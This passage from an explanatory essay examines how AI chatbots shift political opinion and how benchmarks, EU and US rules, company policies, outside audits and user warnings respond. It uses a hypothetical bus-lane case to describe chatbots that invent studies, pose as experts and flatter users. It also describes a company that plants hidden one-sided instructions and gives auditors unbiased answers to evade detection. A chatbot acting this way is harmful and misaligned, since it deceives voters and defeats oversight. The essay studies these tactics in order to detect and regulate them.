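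This is compatible with the main result. Suppose Democrats rate a proposal at 7 on average and Republicans rate it at 3. After a poll, the Democrats are at 7.1 and the Republicans at 3.9. If they talk to chatbots instead, both groups go up by half a point, to 7.5 and 3.5. If the two groups are the same size, the overall average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases. But the gap between them narrows from 4 points to 3.2 after the poll and stays at 4 after the chatbots.

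The spread of opinions (their standard deviation) shows a similar contrast, falling by 0.13 in the polls but rising after the conversations, by 0.11 on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The rise wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so some of it may have come from answering the same questions twice.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which would do little to bring opponents together, but they haven't tested this. A simpler explanation is that the users never met an opponent. In a deliberative poll, a Republican who distrusts postal voting may sit next to someone who can't get to a polling station. A chatbot can describe that person, but only if the subject comes up, and the user doesn't have to answer them. Deliberative polls also give people far longer to change their minds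 than a ten-minute chat.

### Five proposals for Station Road

A chatbot could match a deliberative poll closely by using methods that no organiser of such a poll would allow. Suppose a town holds a deliberative poll on five proposals, and other residents discuss the same proposals with a chatbot. All the figures are invented and show the average change on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Proposal | Poll | Chatbot | How the chatbot moved people |
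|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lane in the morning rush | +0.8 | +0.5 | Invented a study |
| Bus lane all day | −0.4 | −0.2 | Said the neighbours would disapprove |
| Retimed traffic lights | +0.6 | +0.3 | Claimed to be an engineer |
| Free parking for shoppers | −0.6 | −0.3 | Exaggerated the risk to children |
| More residents' permits | +0.1 | +0.2 | Flattered the user |

The two columns of figures have a correlation of 0.98, even though every change in the chatbot's column came from a technique on El-Sayed and colleagues' list. Someone who saw only the figures would conclude that the chatbot influences people in much the same way as a fair discussion does.

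Conversely, an honest chatbot can score badly. Suppose one produces the same figures with good arguments, except on the first proposal. Since the poll, the council has discovered that a morning bus lane would block ambulances. The chatbot mentions this, and support for the lane falls by 0.5 points instead of rising by 0.5. The correlation drops from 0.98 to 0.13, although the chatbot has given residents better information than the poll did. With 65 proposals, one such difference would lower the correlation much less, but a model with newer information might move opinion differently from an old poll on many of them.

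A correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the changes. If the deceptive chatbot had moved people ten times as far on every proposal, the correlation would still be 0.98.

### What the benchmark is good for

Hewitt and colleagues don't claim that matching a poll proves that a chatbot used good methods. They also point out weaknesses in the polls as a standard. Experts must choose what goes into the briefing materials, and nobody can make that choice from a politically neutral position. The polls also go out of date. The researchers left out many questions, including ones on immigration, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect to need new polls on many of the remaining proposals. All the participants were American, and the idea of legitimate influence behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, so people in other traditions might not accept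 it.

They also do not want developers to train chatbots to score well on the benchmark. A developer could adapt the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built to favour replies that moved users towards the polls' results. The chatbot might then learn to lead people to the approved conclusion by any method that worked, including those in the Station Road table. Its score would improve but would be worse evidence of anything worth measuring.

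The benchmark is more useful for finding conversations worth reading. If a model moves people the opposite way from a poll, researchers can read the transcripts to see whether it misled them or told them something the poll's participants didn't know. Hewitt and colleagues are most concerned about differences that would benefit the company that made the model, and their proposals are well suited to finding these. One would allow chatbots to use people's past conversations without informing them. If a company's chatbot made users more favourable to that idea after a poll's participants had turned against it, the transcripts would be worth reading even if the model matched the polls on everything else.

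## Safeguards: laws, company rules and warnings to users

A benchmark can only show that a chatbot has shifted people's political views in a suspicious direction after the shift has happened. Legislators and companies have tried to write rules that apply earlier.

Suppose the town around Station Road is in a European Union country and will soon hold a referendum on the bus lane. A company with a popular chatbot wants the lane built because it also sells software to bus operators. It gives the chatbot a hidden instruction to add two sentences in favour of the lane, and leave out the case against it, whenever a conversation touches on traffic, shopping or commuting. The added sentences are true, and the chatbot never pretends to be human. This is the method from the basic income experiment, except that every user gets arguments for the same side.

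### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The ban binds companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them. It applies only if a case meets all four conditions listed in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
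2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, which the Act explains as appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The bus lane instruction clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second is debatable. Users can read both sentences but can't see why they are there, and philosophers disagree about whether that is manipulation. For the third, an investigator who found the instruction might not have to show that anyone changed their vote, because a distorting objective is enough.

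The fourth condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. The list is open, so a court could add harm to a person's vote. But a resident who votes for a bus lane after hearing one side of the case has not obviously suffered significant harm, and a small average effect would make such harm harder to prove. Under *Recital 29*, lawful advertising is also not in itself harmful manipulation.

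The European Commission argues in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* that the bans should be read narrowly because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It still expects chatbot providers to build in safeguards against manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm, though the guidelines don't bind the courts.

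Article 5 may go further and ban manipulation that nobody intended, which is how the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets it. On that reading, the ban could cover a chatbot that learned deceptive habits in training, although the word "purposefully" in the article makes this disputable.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the changes added two bans to Article 5, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Neither ban concerns political persuasion.

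### Is it enough to know that it's a machine?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. They must also put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

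These duties would cover some of the practices that have caused the most alarm. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 list bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. A campaign that built a bot to pose as a night nurse in an EU town's online forum would break the law. So would a partisan website that posted unlabelled AI articles about the council after checking only the grammar, because the review that exempts such articles from labelling must include checking facts.

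The company with the bus lane instruction complies with Article 50, because its chatbot truthfully identifies itself as AI and the notice need not mention who gave it instructions or why. The Commission says that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings, should also disclose on whose behalf they act. But an agent that plans a resident's shopping trip acts on her behalf, so it could correctly name her and still follow the company's instruction.

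The duty to label text doesn't help either. In one of the Commission's examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, and the summary needs a label. A news summary that a chatbot gives to one user doesn't need one, because nobody else can read it. This makes sense if the label is meant to tell readers that a machine wrote the text, since the user already knows that. But it also means that the law is least strict about answers that opponents can't see.

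The duty to disclose AI interaction does not cover autocomplete, so it would not have applied to the slanted writing assistants in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues. Personal use is also exempt, so a resident who has a chatbot write her letter to the council need not mention it, though Monti thinks she should.

### When is an answer an advertisement?

The EU's rules on political advertising fit the example much better, although legislators didn't write them with chatbots in mind. They have applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), a message can be political advertising if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law. The message can be in any medium, and nobody has to have paid for it, because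 the definition includes an organisation's in-house activities.

Two sentences that a company inserts to win a referendum seem to qualify as a political advertisement. A label would then have to identify them as one, name the sponsor and mention the referendum. A linked notice would give details such as the money involved. If the company complied, users would know that the sentences were part of a campaign and who was behind it.

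The company could still argue that it has no duty to label its message, even though the message is an advertisement. The duty falls on "publishers", which the regulation defines as providers of an advertising service, and a service is an activity that people normally pay for. A company that promotes its own opinion has no client, so it could say that it provides no service and is therefore not a publisher.

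There must also be a clear and substantial link between the message and the vote. Authorities judge this by the content, sponsor, timing and audience, and may not infer a link from the message's effect alone. They could probably establish one for sentences about the bus lane that appeared a month before the referendum. A general slant towards public transport, built into the model years earlier, would be much harder to connect to any vote. A slant that nobody chose would not be covered at all, because nobody designed it to influence anything.

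Article 18 of the regulation also forbids online political advertisers from profiling people using sensitive data such as their political opinions. An instruction like the one in the basic income experiment, which made the side taken depend on each user's beliefs, would probably break that rule if the messages counted as advertising.

### American rules on purchases and bots

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, language models that federal agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless users ask for these judgments or can readily find out about them. The order binds the agencies and applies to companies through their contracts. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models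 reduces persuasive abilities*, place the order in a wider dispute in which Trump and Elon Musk accuse AI of left-wing bias, while prominent Democrats point to racial and other group biases. An earlier version of the article cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that companies would have to measure political bias in models they sell to the government.

If the bus lane were in Ohio, the order would not affect what the company's public chatbot told residents. An agency that had bought the same chatbot could object, but the company could remove the instruction from the agency's version and leave it in everyone else's.

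State rules affect ordinary users more directly. California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to deceive people online about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote or sell them something. Clearly disclosing that the bot is artificial is enough to comply. Like the disclosure rules for campaign texts in California and North Dakota, the law concerns only whether the speaker is human, so a chatbot that disclosed it was artificial but hid its purpose would comply.

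Because the bot law focuses on elections, it also leaves out much of the collective process of forming political will. Someone who used a bot to campaign for a ballot measure as an invented nurse could break it. If they used the same persona to write to a regulator about gas heaters, they would not be trying to influence an election, so any limits would have to come from other laws, such as those against impersonating real people.

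### What the companies forbid

Company rules can cover things that no law does, but each company writes and enforces its own rules and decides when to change them. In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four dangers that it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks before releasing a model. It took persuasion off the list in April 2025 and said it would handle the problem through its rules on use and model behaviour. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic's equivalent policy set no threshold for persuasion in 2025 and concentrated on dangers such as biological weapons and automated AI research.

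The difference has limited bearing on Station Road, because Google's threshold covers models that could change beliefs and behaviour systematically enough to cause severe harm on a large scale. Two sentences about a bus lane there would fall far below that threshold.

Usage policies deal with smaller abuses. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic relaxed a broad ban on campaign material in September 2025 and has since focused on deception, election disruption and voter targeting. In 2024, Google made its Gemini chatbot decline most election questions, but by autumn 2026 Gemini was answering them.

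If a bus company had built its chatbot on OpenAI's model and added the instruction, OpenAI could close the company's account. In the example, however, the chatbot's own developer wrote the instruction. A usage policy is an agreement with customers and gives outsiders little power over the company that wrote it. A consumer protection agency might treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would first have to learn about the instruction.

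Some companies also publish tests of their models' neutrality. In November 2025 Anthropic described a test with 1,350 pairs of requests for help, each pair written from opposite political positions. A model scored well if it gave both sides equally good help. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 per cent of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 per cent and GPT-5 in 89 per cent. A month earlier OpenAI had estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Both companies chose their own questions and criteria, although Anthropic released its test for others to use. Neither company's test would detect an instruction to a model about a local issue, such as a road in one town, unless somebody added a question about it.

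### How an outsider could catch the instruction

The motorists' association could add that question itself, since an audit needs only the chatbot's answers. It would go roughly like this:

1. Write a set of prompts. Some ask about the lane directly, others ask for help with errands or commuting, and some concern unrelated subjects as a control.
2. Send each prompt many times from new accounts, through the same app that residents use.
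3. Record whether each answer mentions the lane, which side it favours and which of the main arguments it includes.
4. Repeat this every week and compare the results with earlier weeks and with other companies' chatbots.

Unprompted mentions are the easiest sign to detect. Suppose an ordinary chatbot brings up the lane in 2 per cent of its answers about errands, and the instructed one does so in 25 per cent, about as often as the basic income chatbot mentioned its subject in the researchers' own test. If the association collects 100 answers from each, the chance that the ordinary chatbot will mention the lane in ten or more is less than 1 in 10,000.

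A slant in direct answers takes more work. Suppose the share of answers that favour the lane rises from 50 to 60 per cent between two weeks. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two shares would typically vary by chance, is approximately:

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of answers each week)

With 100 answers a week, the standard error of the change between two weeks is about 7 percentage points, so a rise of 10 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 answers it falls to 2.2 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain the same rise. The same comparison can reveal omissions. If the share of answers that mention the lane's cost drops from 80 to 30 per cent, something has changed, even if each answer reads like a fair summary.

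Comparing the chatbot with others helps to show what changed. A new council study would probably affect every chatbot that searches the web, whereas a secret instruction would affect only one company's. But even if only one company's chatbot changed, the cause might be an innocent update to the model. To prove that somebody gave the instruction, an investigator would need the company's internal records, which a regulator may be able to demand but the motorists' association can't.

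A company could also try to recognise auditors and give them unbiased answers, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut their emissions during them. Auditors could respond by asking volunteers to share their real conversations. This would also reveal instructions that depend on a user's history, but the volunteers would give up some privacy. The larger obstacle is that national auditors are unlikely to ask about Station Road, and the residents who would ask may not know how to run an audit.

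### Can a warning protect users?

Warnings might help users protect themselves if rules and audits fail. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning stated that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. A control group saw no warning. Everyone then talked to a model that argued against their position, or for a randomly chosen side if they were near the middle.

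In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some of them also learned which side the model would argue for. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 59 per cent). Knowing the model's side in advance made no detectable difference.

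The one-half figure depends on how the researchers combined the results. They calculated the percentage reduction for each topic and type of argument, then averaged the percentages. When they averaged the raw figures instead, the warnings reduced the change by 2.06 points on a 100-point scale. The average change without a warning was 8.42 points, so by this rough comparison the reduction was about a quarter. Both methods show that the warnings worked, but one-half is not a reliable prediction of their effect on a particular issue.

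The result still contrasts with the autocomplete experiments, in which warnings had no effect. An open argument may be easier to resist than autocomplete suggestions, though nobody has tested both with the same warning. Science News also reports that people who know more about how AI models work are harder for the models to persuade.

The company has no reason to show Station Road's residents the warning, so a school, a newspaper or the election office would have to do it, perhaps weeks before the relevant conversation. In both experiments, people saw the warning shortly before they talked to the model, and nobody knows how long its effect lasts. Even residents who took the warning seriously might not be on guard when they asked for a shopping route. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, gave Science News a similar example, in which a user asks about dinner and the chatbot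 mentions that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

### Does suspicion spread to accurate answers?

A warning that made people distrust everything a chatbot told them would protect them from lies but also lead them to reject true information. Orchinik and Rand asked about trust in generative AI before and after the conversations. The warnings lowered it by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, which could be chance, and a drop of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely. But people who still trust AI in general can dismiss a correct answer, and the researchers did not test the warnings with a chatbot meant to correct a mistake.

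DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a different kind of warning in that situation. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, which was instructed not to invent evidence, then tried to change each participant's mind in three rounds of conversation.

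Beforehand, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and another quarter read an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. For half of this group, the warning also described political donations or statements by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

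| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Bias towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced the correction by 0.34 points, or 28 per cent. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the share who abandoned it completely fell from 34 to 22 per cent. The even-handed notice had no measurable effect.

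Democrats read a warning that the model leaned right, and Republicans read one that it leaned left. Both warnings worked, even though they were about the same model. A politician who wants supporters to ignore a chatbot's corrections can therefore call it biased, whether or not it is. The strongest warning also slightly reduced people's trust in chatbots (by 0.10 standard deviations) and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20).

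Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more. In Habermas's terms, they were more willing to say no and ask for reasons, as a listener in a discussion should. But they seem to have done so because they associated the model with their opponents, not because its arguments were weak.

The two studies suggest that warning people that a chatbot may have a motive works, while warning them only that chatbots make mistakes does little. They don't show that the warnings make people better at telling good answers from bad. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an honest or a slanted chatbot, with or without the same warning.

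Whether a warning weakens honest answers as well as slanted ones matters because honest answers may be far more common. Suppose residents have 100 conversations with chatbots about the bus lane. In 95, an honest chatbot brings the user 4 points closer to an accurate view. In the other 5, a slanted chatbot moves the user 8 points further away. The total gain is 95 × 4 − 5 × 8 = 340 points, and a warning that halved both effects would reduce it to 170. The same warning would be worth having on a campaign's own website, where every conversation is meant to persuade.

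### The free-speech objection

A newspaper may endorse a bus lane and persuade its readers, so a company should arguably be free to do the same through its chatbot. A regulator that can punish one-sided answers can punish opinions, and since nobody agrees on what manipulation is, companies can't know in advance which answers are safe. A cautious company would make its chatbot refuse to discuss politics, which would most hurt people who can't afford other help.

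The political advertising rules show that this worry is realistic, even though they prohibit no opinions. Google and Meta responded by stopping political advertising in the EU. The encyclopedia entry *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* records warnings that the rules' broad definition of political advertising could discourage groups from speaking about subjects such as abortion or domestic violence when a law is under discussion. Small charities may decide to keep quiet because compliance is harder for them to afford than for large parties.

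Still, the objection is much stronger against a ban than against disclosure. The EU regulation does not regulate the content of advertisements, and it exempts opinions expressed in a personal capacity and editorial content that nobody has paid a third party to place. A newspaper publishes its endorsement openly, where its rivals can read and answer it. If the company behind the chatbot had to print its name beside its two sentences, it could still make the same arguments, but no longer in secret.

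The burden on small groups is a reason to keep the duty simple and to place it on companies that write instructions for widely used chatbots. The duty would cover instructions to machines, so it need not apply to a person who writes under a pseudonym.

### Who decides what counts as neutral?

The American order raises a different worry, that a government buying AI systems may define neutrality in a way that favours its own political opinions. The order's title names the bias its author most wants to remove. A company that hopes for federal contracts might also adjust its public model, since maintaining two versions is expensive, and the government's preferences would then reach people who never use a federal service. Fisher and colleagues argue that no answer is neutral from every point of view, which makes the danger greater because an official can find fault with almost any model.

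Defenders of the order can reply that every buyer specifies what it wants, and that a public agency shouldn't use a chatbot that campaigns for a party. They can add that someone defines neutrality either way. Without the order, a few companies define it for hundreds of millions of people, who can't vote them out. Monti's charge of domination applies in both cases, since the people who receive the answers have little say in the standard.

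Governments could reduce the problem by leaving the test to a body that the governing party doesn't control, letting opposing parties contribute questions, and publishing the questions with the results. The parties would still disagree about how to score an answer on abortion or immigration.

Disclosing instructions avoids much of this dispute. The order itself allows partisan judgments that users can readily see. A general rule would require any company to publish the political instructions it gives its chatbot, so officials would not have to decide whether two sentences about a bus lane were balanced. Residents could read that the company had told the chatbot to argue for the lane, and make up their own minds about its reasons. As with xAI's published prompts, though, the list might be incomplete, and it would not reveal a slant that came from training.
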